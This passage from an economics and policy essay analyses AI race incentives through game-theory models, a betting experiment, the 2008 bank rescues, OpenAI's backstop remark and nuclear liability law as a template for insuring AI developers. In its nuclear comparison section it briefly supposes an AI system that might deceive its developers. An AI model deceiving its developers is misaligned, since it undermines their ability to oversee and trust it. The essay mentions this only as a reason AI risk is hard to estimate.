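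Tan also assumes in the basic model that both systems are equally safe. If a racer instead believes its own system has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% chance, the advantage of deploying first rises from $620 billion to $1,620 billion, and it rises further if the catastrophe is bigger. The people most afraid of AI may therefore be in the greatest hurry if they also think they are the most careful. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who can't all be right about being the safest. A racer that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to wait.

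The winner-takes-all prize also matters, because neither racer would gain by going first if the two were going to split the prize equally. Tan's assumption that both would lose the same amount is less important. The cancellation requires only that each racer lose as much if its rival deploys as if it deploys itself.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result by starting before the race is under way. Two countries choose between careful development and a faster kind that neglects safety. One of them will certainly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of the work that human minds do, and if either country hurries, both bear a shared loss. Restraint here means developing AGI carefully rather than giving it up. Mutual restraint is stable if

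shared loss > extra chance of winning from hurrying alone × (value of coming first − value of coming second).

Suppose coming first is worth $8 trillion more than coming second, and hurrying alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. The expected gain from hurrying is then $2 trillion. If the shared loss is smaller than that, each country hurries whatever the other does, even if both would prefer mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If the loss is larger, neither country wants to hurry while the other holds back.

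However, mutual hurrying is also still stable. A country that expects its rival to hurry faces the shared loss either way, and hurrying too raises its chance of winning from 25% to 50%. Tan's cancellation applies again here. The two papers differ in what they assume each side expects the other to do, and hardly at all in their mathematics.

In a version with repeated choices, Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Each side can then deter the other from cheating by threatening to hurry permanently in response. The researchers stress that each side must be able to check what the other is doing, because undetected cheating can't be punished. The model treats countries as the players and assumes they can direct their own companies. Restraint is easier to enforce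 among rival companies within one country than among rival countries, because a government can impose the same rules on all the companies.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise describe the race between countries as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same. A 2026 essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates that an agreement not to build is stable once the risk reaches 10% if extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 1% if it is 99 times as bad. These are the racers' break-even risks, so the founder's limits apply here as well. Fear of death gives a racer a reason to keep an agreement when the danger is above its personal limit and it trusts the other side to keep the agreement too. If the danger is below that limit but above society's, both racers would go ahead even if they trusted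 each other completely.

Companies also choose how carefully to race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

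In this model, the prospect of dying with everyone else gives developers a reason to want rules that bind all companies, but much less reason to slow down alone. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may explain why executives call for regulation while spending billions on the technology they warn about. If one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less to fear from it. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few competitors it can also make AGI safer.

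### A race in the laboratory

Most of this work is theory, and there is little evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. Each round, they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

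A winner could still lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. At a maximum of 90%, a winner who chose unsafe development 56.4% of the time would have had about a 51% chance of losing those earnings. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. A separate test of people's taste for gambling did not predict their choices either.

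The rival's behaviour was a much stronger predictor. The odds of a player making an unsafe choice more than doubled after their opponent made one. This association came from an exploratory analysis and can't establish that one player's recklessness caused the other's, but it fits the models in which racers hold back only if they expect others to do the same. Players had a lot to gain from mutual restraint. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose safe development would have earned about £1.18 each, while two who never did would have averaged 14 pence.

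The experiment is weak evidence about extinction. The loss was a small sum of money, and it fell only on a player who won or tied the race. A player who expected to lose could therefore choose unsafe development for the extra pay at little risk. Under Tan's assumptions, a catastrophe harms the loser as much as the winner. A better test of whether a shared loss makes people careful would let one player's carelessness wipe out both players' earnings.

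### Would everyone else take the same gamble?

Even if fear of death made developers perfectly careful, the arrangement might still be unfair. A bus driver who bets £1,000 that he can get over a level crossing before the train comes will die with his passengers if he is wrong. They can still complain that he alone would keep the winnings, that nobody asked them, and that he controls the bus. His willingness to risk his own life does matter, because it suggests that he sincerely thinks he will make it, and he isn't imposing a danger on others that he refuses to face himself. But it isn't evidence that the passengers would have agreed to the risk.

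Some of the other people who would die in a catastrophe might still accept the risk, because they could also benefit from the technology. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes roughly this case. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will eventually die, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and even ageing. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. On many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

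The old and the ill have the most to gain. If success would give everyone 200 more years of healthy life, and people care only about their expected number of years, an 80-year-old with eight years left should accept up to a 96% risk of death (1 − 8 ÷ 200), and a child with 75 years left up to 62.5%. Their interests differ more sharply over waiting. If a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 20% to 5%, an immediate launch would give each of them 160 years on average. Waiting would give the child about 200, but the 80-year-old would probably die before the launch.

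So people who face the same catastrophe can want very different things, and a developer who says "I would die too" has told us only about her own stake. Her wish to live longer may even make her less cautious. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that for an individual, building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. With that much to gain, the founder would accept a risk far above 9%. Barnett assumes that selfish people will be careful because they want to live, but that wish also gives them a reason to hurry if they expect AI to cure ageing.

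Bostrom's case is a serious challenge to the assumption that the public would refuse the gamble. It depends on AI delivering enormous medical gains, and it leaves out future generations, whose interests would make Jones's planner far more cautious. The public also seems to want a slower pace. In a February 2026 Pew survey cited in the same essay, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. They weren't asked about a gamble that could give them 200 more years of life, so the survey doesn't settle whether they would take it. But if many people would accept the gamble, it should be possible to ask them. Bostrom's argument supports taking a risk at the right time, which a public body could do as well as a private company. It doesn't explain why developers should make the decision or keep the profits.

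### Disasters that developers could survive

The discussion so far concerns extinction, but most of the disasters people fear from AI would leave survivors. A pandemic that killed 1% of the world's population would kill about 80 million people. A rich developer with early warning, a remote house and excellent doctors might face only a tenth of the average danger, or a 0.1% chance of dying. If success is worth as much to her as a tenth of her remaining life, concern for her own survival would stop her from launching only if the pandemic was at least about 99% likely.

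She would have other reasons to stop, such as conscience, fear of prison and the prospect of losing her company. But those reasons depend on her character and the law, and the company can lose no more than its assets. Its rivals may be just as well protected from larger losses. In Abraham and colleagues' analysis, the shared loss makes restraint stable only if it falls on the racers themselves, so the prospect of a disaster that mostly kills other people does little to restrain them, even if the death toll is very high.

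Delay can protect developers from a catastrophe, as money can. Grace notes that in many scenarios the catastrophe comes decades after the decisions that caused it, as people gradually hand over resources and control to AI systems. A 70-year-old investor could enjoy the gains from such a decision for the rest of his life and die of natural causes before the harm arrived.

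## The 2008 bank rescues and the question of a government backstop for AI companies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, America's big banks borrowed heavily to invest in mortgages. When house prices fell, the losses threatened the whole financial system, and the US government rescued many of the firms involved. The banks' leaders had helped cause the crisis, but some came out of it richer than they had been in 2000. "Privatized gains, socialized losses" became a common description of the result. Critics now apply the phrase to AI companies, which are borrowing on a large scale to build data centres.

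### How borrowing, rescues and bonuses rewarded risk

Suppose a bank's owners put in $4 billion and borrow $96 billion, so that they have $100 billion to invest. They are considering a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining $4 billion and a 10% chance of losing $50 billion.

| | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +$4 billion | −$4 billion | +$3.2 billion |
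| Lenders | 0 | −$46 billion | −$4.6 billion |
| Both together | +$4 billion | −$50 billion | −$1.4 billion |

If the whole $100 billion were their own, the owners would refuse the gamble because it loses money on average. With most of it borrowed, they double their $4 billion stake nine times out of ten and otherwise lose only that stake.

Lenders can normally prevent this by charging for the risk. Here they would need about $5.1 billion in extra interest if the gamble succeeded. That is more than the gamble earns, so the bank would drop it. But lenders who expect the government to repay them have no reason to charge extra, so the gamble goes ahead and taxpayers take over the expected loss of $4.6 billion. The owners benefit from the expected rescue even if it never saves their shares, because it keeps the bank's borrowing cheap. A firm is "too big to fail" when its collapse would hurt so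 many others that lenders expect a rescue whatever the government says beforehand.

Bonuses add to the problem. If the bank repeats the gamble every year and pays its chief executive 1% of profits in cash, he collects $40 million in each good year and has, on average, nine good years before the collapse. When the bank collapses, he keeps those bonuses but loses his future pay and the value of any shares he still owns, so his incentives depend on how many shares he has already sold.

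### What the executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers kept

JPMorgan bought the investment bank Bear Stearns in an emergency sale in March 2008, and its rival Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September. Many commentators assumed that the top executives had lost their fortunes along with their firms. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, checked company filings for the top five executives at each bank and found otherwise:

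| Top five executives, in 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Total taken out | $1,433 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |

Neither Bear Stearns nor Lehman took back any of its executives' bonuses. Investors who held shares in the banks from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money, while the executives finished roughly $600 million ahead at Bear Stearns and $400 million ahead at Lehman.

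They also lost a great deal. James Cayne, Bear Stearns's former chief executive, sold shares for $61 million in 2008 that had been worth $963 million at their peak. Lehman's Richard Fuld had a paper loss of $931 million. Each man lost more from the peak than he had taken out over the whole period, about $377 million for Cayne and $523 million for Fuld.

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) had already used such losses to argue that bad incentives were not to blame. At the end of 2006, the chief executives of 95 banks held shares and options worth $88 million on average, more than ten times their yearly pay. They didn't sell in anticipation of the crisis, so they presumably didn't see it coming.

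Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the executives didn't foresee the collapse. They argue that the banks took many of the fatal risks years earlier, when executives were selling shares every year and so gained from a high short-term price, even if it raised the chance of ruin later. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked at sales in 2007 and 2008, which can't settle whether the earlier sales encouraged those risks. Sanjai Bhagat and Brian Bolton, in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, studied the 14 largest US financial institutions and mostly sided with Bebchuk and colleagues. The chief executives of those institutions earned $649 million more than their shares lost in 2008, according to Maclean's in *Another CEO scandal*. None of this proves that pay caused the risk-taking, and Bebchuk and colleagues claim only that nobody can rule it out. They recommended tying pay more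 closely to long-term results, as regulators later tried to do.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chief executives owned more stock did worse in the crisis, with returns about 10% lower for each standard deviation of extra ownership. This result matters more for AI than the argument over who sold what. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think these executives took risks that looked good for shareholders and turned out badly. They may be right, but risks that look good for shareholders can be bad for everyone else, as in the example above. Earlier research they cite makes this point about banks with insured deposits. Giving an AI executive more shares may likewise make her serve shareholders better without making anyone else safer.

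### How much of the loss did taxpayers bear?

Congress authorised $700 billion for the main rescue programme, the Troubled Asset Relief Program, in October 2008. It later cut the limit to $475 billion, and the Treasury paid out about $443 billion. The Congressional Budget Office puts the final cost to taxpayers at about $31 billion. The Treasury made a profit on the part that went to banks, putting in $245 billion and getting back about $275 billion. Separately, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac drew about $190 billion from the Treasury and have since paid it more than $300 billion in dividends.

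The government also offered support nominally worth trillions of dollars. A House resolution by Representative Greg Casar (2026) lists guarantees for money market funds and bank debt, along with the Federal Reserve's purchase of more than $1 trillion of mortgage-backed securities. These totals are a poor measure of what taxpayers lost, because a guarantee costs nothing if nobody claims on it, and the Federal Reserve got assets for its money.

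Even with repayment, the rescue wasn't free, because taxpayers took a risk for which private investors would have charged far more. But most of the public's losses came from the crisis itself. According to Casar's resolution, more than 10 million homeowners lost their houses, unemployment reached almost 10%, and, by one estimate, as much as $30.2 trillion of wealth was lost. The rescue programme's final cost was about a thousandth of that. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, outsiders lost far more in the recession than the rescue cost, and most of them received no compensation.

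The rescue's defenders can fairly reply that the recession would have been worse if more banks had failed. Governments find it hard to refuse a rescue for the same reason, so lenders came to expect one.

### OpenAI and the word "backstop"

By November 2025 OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to data centres and infrastructure, while its yearly revenue was around $20 billion, according to Storyboard18. At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that government might help with the financing. KION quoted her as describing "the backstop, the guarantee, that allows the financing to happen". She said this would make loans cheaper and let the company borrow more with the same amount of equity. The expectation of a government rescue had the same effects for banks.

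Friar corrected herself within hours, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her revised position that building industrial capacity requires the private sector and government to play their part. The next day Sam Altman posted that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" (Tom's Hardware, *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*, 2025). He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions.

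David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, promised that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI* quotes his reason, which was that the country had at least five major companies building frontier models, and if one failed, others would take its place. Other officials said a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

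In a letter to the White House published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that OpenAI had asked in October for a semiconductor tax credit to cover data centres, and for grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act. She suspected OpenAI of deliberately entangling itself so deeply in the economy that the government would have to step in. The written requests are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than one remark on a stage, but they don't establish that strategy. Unlike the tax credit, which lowers building costs whether or not the project succeeds, a loan guarantee creates moral hazard of the kind seen in 2008 because it pays out only if the borrower fails.

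A year later, the argument had moved on to less direct forms of support. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) borrows a distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief. Its covert examples include a bill the Senate passed in November 2026 that would help companies build data centres and power supplies, and a Securities and Exchange Commission decision to exempt some data centre debt from key requirements. Calling the bill a bailout stretches the word, since faster building permits don't repay anyone when a company fails. Another example is more relevant to catastrophic harm. On 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, which Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say would protect AI developers from damages after hacks.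 Such a limit would leave victims with losses that the company could have paid for.

The government also intervened that month at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports about his private life raised national security concerns. The sector lost $500 billion in value in the first six days, according to Schiff's *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026). President Trump called for Huang's return, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after input from senior officials, as Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Some critics called the intervention the first AI bailout, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). Investors may reasonably conclude that the administration would intervene if AI shares collapsed,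 although restoring a chief executive is very different from paying a company's debts.

### Is any AI company too big to fail?

Sacks's argument that others would replace a failed company holds for customers, who could switch to a rival if OpenAI closed. Its lenders would still lose their money, though, and in 2008 losses of that kind spread from firm to firm. A crash in AI shares that mostly hurt shareholders would look more like the end of the technology boom in 2000, when many people lost their jobs but the banks did not collapse.

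So a great deal depends on who has lent to the industry. Schiff lists banks, private credit funds, insurers and pension funds, and says that complicated corporate structures obscure who ultimately holds the risk. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) describes one way a rescue could happen without a vote in Congress. Private equity firms own life insurers that hold AI-related loans, and if an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. Policyholders therefore have less reason to ask what their insurer has bought.

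The industry's size also makes a rescue more tempting. Casar's resolution says that ten or fewer AI-related companies are together worth more than $27 trillion, or over 80% of annual US output. Most of that is share value, which measures how much investors could lose rather than how far the losses would spread through unpaid debts.

The resolution opposes emergency loans, guarantees and cash for insolvent AI companies and for financial firms exposed to them. *'Let Them Fail'* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that thirteen House Democrats backed it days before their party won control of Congress. But the resolution is nonbinding (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*), and even a binding law could be repealed in a crisis. Schiff himself recalls that both parties reluctantly approved the 2008 rescue. A promise to let companies fail is more believable if their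 failure would do little damage, so limiting how much banks and insurers can lend to the industry would probably do more to prevent a bailout than the promise alone.

### Why a rescue would not help the victims of a catastrophe

A backstop for data centre loans would repay lenders but do nothing for people harmed by an AI system, whereas government cover for nuclear accidents exists to compensate outsiders. Protecting lenders could also make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose lenders had supplied $500 billion of the $800 billion at stake in the first worked example, leaving shareholders with only $300 billion to lose. If the lenders expected the government to repay them even after the disaster, they would charge nothing for the risk, and the shareholders' break-even risk would rise from 20% to 40%. Without that expectation, the lenders would charge for the risk, which would bring the break-even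 figure back to 20%.

Society's break-even risk in that example was 2.9%. Even if a promise never to rescue an AI company were fully credible, its shareholders would still be willing to accept about seven times that risk.

The 2008 rescue worked as well as it did because the crisis had left the country's houses, factories and workers in place. The government could borrow cheaply, lend to banks until the panic passed, and get its money back when prices recovered. After an engineered pandemic, the government could still compensate survivors, but it couldn't bring back the dead, and it might have to raise the money from a ruined economy. No rescue would be possible if a catastrophe destroyed the government or killed everyone.

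## Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. In exchange, reactor owners must guarantee money for victims in advance and give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation. These terms are written into law, whereas the banks' lenders in 2008 relied on a rescue that no law had promised them. International treaties on nuclear liability later copied much of the Act's arrangement, and some researchers now propose a version of it for AI.

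### Why companies would not build reactors without a cap

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but reactors were hard to insure. Insurers usually set prices from past claims and spread their losses over many customers. Reactors had no history of claims, there were very few of them, and the worst accident would be unlike anything insurers had ever paid for. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report drafted for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, describes how insurers formed a pool that offered $60 million of cover. That was at least four times what they had offered any other American industry, but a serious accident could cost far more.

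Francis McCune, a vice president of General Electric, told Congress that without a new law he would recommend halting work on the Dresden power station. Westinghouse gave a similar warning about a test reactor. When the Act came up for renewal in 1975, industry witnesses said that makers of pumps and valves might withdraw, since a company that earned little from nuclear power could lose everything in one accident. A federal district court quoted this testimony in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977) and concluded that managers had wanted assurance that "someone besides their stockholders would run the major risks".

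These witnesses stood to gain from a cap, so they may have exaggerated their reluctance. But that reluctance fits Shavell's model, since General Electric and Westinghouse had a great deal to lose. Fear of liability was stopping them from building reactors at all. Congress judged that nuclear power would benefit the public enough to make this too much deterrence. A sceptic could reply that the people who knew most about reactors were unwilling to risk their own companies on them.

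The 1957 Act added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million of insurance and capped total liability at $560 million, about $5 billion in 2019 prices. Investors still want this kind of protection. Japan agreed in March 2026 to help finance small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but its lenders feared they might have to pay for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had given them only verbal assurances that they would not have to pay.

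### Who pays after an accident today

Reactor owners have since taken over the government's share. In 1975 Congress required them to cover one another's accidents, and by 1982 there were enough large reactors to replace the federal money entirely. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for an accident at one large reactor:

| Source of money | Amount |
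|---|---|
| Private insurance on the site | $500 million |
| Payments from the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| A possible 5% surcharge on those payments | about $0.8 billion |
| Total the industry must pay | about $16.3 billion |
| Anything above that | Congress decides |

The owners' payments are called retrospective premiums because they are due only after an accident at any site has exhausted that site's insurance. Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years. If the damage exceeds the total, Congress must consider further compensation, but the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme for new reactors to the end of 2065. Existing reactors keep their cover for as long as they operate.

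After a serious release, victims must show that the radiation caused them a loss and how large it was, but not that anyone was careless. The Act's largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and asked them to return any unspent money. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that the families returned several thousand dollars. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the site's own coverage. No American accident has yet required other reactor owners to contribute.

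### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say the liability cap gives the nuclear industry free insurance from the public. If an accident caused damage above the cap, the reactor's neighbours would go uncompensated for the excess unless Congress had taxpayers cover it. Neighbours cannot easily protect themselves, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

The value of this insurance can be roughly calculated. Arceneaux and colleagues collected reactor owners' estimates of the offsite damage from their most extreme projected accidents, which ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The highest figure is $40.5 billion more than the industry would have to pay. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. If every meltdown did $56.8 billion of damage, insurance for the $40.5 billion gap would be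 worth about $2 million a year for each reactor. If only one in a hundred did, it would be worth about $20,000. Henry Kendall, a physicist who testified against the Act in the 1977 case, thought meltdowns were about ten times more likely than the study did, which would raise both figures tenfold. For comparison, the average site pays about $1.5 million a year for its first $500 million of cover.

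The cap could still be worth far more to the companies than it costs the public on average. Insurers charge extra for risks they cannot estimate, and in 1957 manufacturers said they would not build without protection. Critics who say the industry depends on the cap and defenders who say its expected cost is small can therefore both be right.

Residents near two planned power stations in North and South Carolina challenged the Act in court. The district court struck it down in 1977, finding that the Act encouraged irresponsibility and left a few victims to bear the cost of something that benefited society as a whole. The court said a major accident was not "the kind of risk which responsible government or business places upon bystanders".

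The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). It held that a guaranteed fund, payable without proof of fault, was a fair substitute for suing a utility that might soon run out of money. Chief Justice Warren Burger rejected the concern that the Act would encourage carelessness. He pointed out that reactors still needed a licence and that a utility would probably suffer the largest losses from its own accident. Possible bankruptcy, he wrote, was "no small incentive" to be careful. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what insurers paid out for claims against the plant, which supports his point about losses. Still, the threat of bankruptcy gives a utility no added reason to prevent losses beyond the value of what it owns.

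Liability itself adds little deterrence under the Act. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners split the remaining $9.5 billion equally across all 95 reactors, at $100 million each. The owner of the reactor that failed pays no more for it than another owner pays for a perfectly run reactor. Without the Act, the accident could have bankrupted a utility worth $5 billion.

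Defenders reply that sharing the cost gives every owner a reason to watch the others. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), a paper on what AI policy could borrow from nuclear insurance, describes how this works. The insurers' pool sends specialist engineers to inspect reactors and shares their findings with policyholders. Utilities also run their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

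That is good evidence that owners can discipline one another. The insurance scheme's own effect on safety is harder to measure, because the NRC also inspects reactors and can shut them down. Each owner's payment after an accident is the same whether its reactor is safe or dangerous. In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout makes a similar criticism of the fees the government charged for its own cover. They depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so operators could not lower them by running the plant more carefully.

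### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japan's law, by contrast, put no limit on what a reactor's owner owed victims, but required only about $1.1 billion of insurance or other security. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors released radiation. The public suffered more than $90 billion of damage, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Arceneaux and colleagues put the total above $200 billion, apparently including the cleanup.

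The owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), could not pay sums like these, but the government needed a functioning company to compensate victims, clean up the site and keep supplying electricity to Tokyo. The government set up a fund to advance the compensation money, and in 2012 it took majority control of TEPCO for 1 trillion yen. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear utilities are repaying the fund over decades, so Japan spread the cost among reactor owners after the accident, while the United States had arranged to do so in advance. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their money, and some later sued its former executives. Its lenders avoided the losses that a bankruptcy would have caused them.

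The American scheme would not have fully covered Fukushima either. The industry's limit for an accident at one reactor is less than a fifth of the $90 billion. For an accident involving three reactors, the Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion, a little over half. Even that could be hard to collect. If the yearly maximum applied separately to each reactor's accident, owners could owe about $74 million a year for every reactor they had, and Arceneaux and colleagues found that smaller owners might struggle with yearly payments above $50 million.

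Unlimited liability put all of TEPCO's value at stake, but the company was still badly prepared. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 accident encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts while following formal procedures. The accident shows that the threat of ruin is a weak deterrent when managers don't believe the disaster will happen, although a single case can't show that a liability cap would have been just as safe.

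### Trout's proposal for AI developers

Trout proposes that frontier AI developers bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Exclusive liability means that victims could claim only from the developer, not, for example, from a business using its model. The proposal would cap developers' total liability and require them to insure against it.

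Compulsory insurance would affect even founders who think catastrophe is impossible, because they would have to pay a premium now, based on someone else's estimate of the risk. Trout adds that the most successful developers are likely to be those that underestimate the danger most. He also expects insurers to inspect developers, fund safety research and press for stricter rules, as they have done in other industries. Since no single insurer could cover such large losses, insurers would have to form a pool, and would not undercut one another by demanding less safety.

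Trout argues that a liability cap need not weaken deterrence, because a company can never pay more than it has. This holds only if the cap is well above the company's value, as he recommends. He suggests that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was worth that much in 2024, but Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth almost nine times that amount.

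The company in the first worked example was worth $800 billion and stood to gain $200 billion from a launch that risked $10 trillion of damage. Suppose that insurers know the risk and charge a fair premium, and that the company owes nothing beyond the insured amount and keeps its value after the disaster:

| Cap, fully insured | Premium at 5% risk | Shareholders' break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| No cap and no insurance | None | 20% |
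| $200 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
| $2 trillion | $100 billion | 9% |
| $6.7 trillion | $333 billion | 2.9%, the same as society's |

With a $200 billion cap, shareholders would accept far more risk than with no scheme, because the law would protect most of the company's assets. The company's share price would probably collapse after a disaster, which would restore some of the deterrence. But a cap improves on ordinary liability only if it is very high, and private insurers could not cover anywhere near that much. The 23 companies in the nuclear pool had more than $300 billion of combined surplus capital in 2019, but after six decades the pool offers $500 million of coverage per site.

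Lawmakers could instead require as much insurance as the market will sell and leave liability above that amount uncapped. Insurers would still inspect developers, and developers' own assets would remain at risk. Premiums could stay affordable without a legal cap, contrary to what Trout would argue, because an insurer can limit its own policy even when the law does not limit what the policyholder owes.

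### How far AI resembles nuclear power

Nuclear power suits pooled liability unusually well. The United States has 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). The NRC knows where each one is and can refuse a licence to an owner without insurance. A government could also identify the few companies that train frontier models, but would find it much harder to track a copied or stolen model. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that outsiders cause if the plant's security was inadequate. They argue that AI developers should likewise be liable for misuse of their systems.

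Pooling would also work differently with so few companies. If five developers split the bill for a $10 trillion disaster equally, each would owe $2 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth at its debut, and the disaster would probably cut all their share prices at once. Joint liability would give each developer a strong reason to watch the others, but AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Electric utilities have mostly served different regions and could share safety advice freely.

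The 1957 bargain also gave companies a liability cap they badly needed. AI developers have already built and sold their systems without a cap, so they might concede less in return for one than General Electric did. Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that a cap could reward developers who document their safety practices thoroughly. They also warn that a cap limits compensation without reducing the danger.

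Estimating the risk would be harder too. For the 1975 study, engineers identified about 130,000 ways a reactor accident could unfold, then focused on the ten they considered most likely. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI system that might deceive its developers or help someone design a pathogen. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that even deciding what counts as an insurable "AI incident" could cause disputes. Insurers may also leave once a catastrophe seems more plausible. One member left the American nuclear pool after Fukushima, although the accident had cost the pool nothing.

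The most important difference between nuclear power and frontier AI is the size of the worst case. A meltdown can ruin a region, but it can't spread from person to person or copy itself. The highest American estimate of the damage from a meltdown, $56.8 billion, is about three and a half times what the industry would pay after an accident at one reactor. The estimated cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States is about a thousand times that payment.

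Trout's companion paper proposes government insurance for disasters that private insurers could not cover, including extinction. Before each large training run, a developer would pay a fee based on the expected harm, and the government would spend the money on safety research and other AI programmes. The fee resembles the tax that Guerreiro and colleagues analysed, which is charged before any harm occurs, and it could influence a developer even if the disaster would leave nobody to sue. To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves. To reward honesty, it would pay respondents more for answers that were more common than the group had predicted.

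The fee would be only as accurate as the risk estimate used to set it. At the 5% risk in the worked example, the fee would be $500 billion and the company would stay out. If the experts put the risk at 0.5%, the fee would be $50 billion and the company would go ahead. Kendall and the Reactor Safety Study differed by about the same factor of ten in their estimates of the risk of a reactor meltdown.

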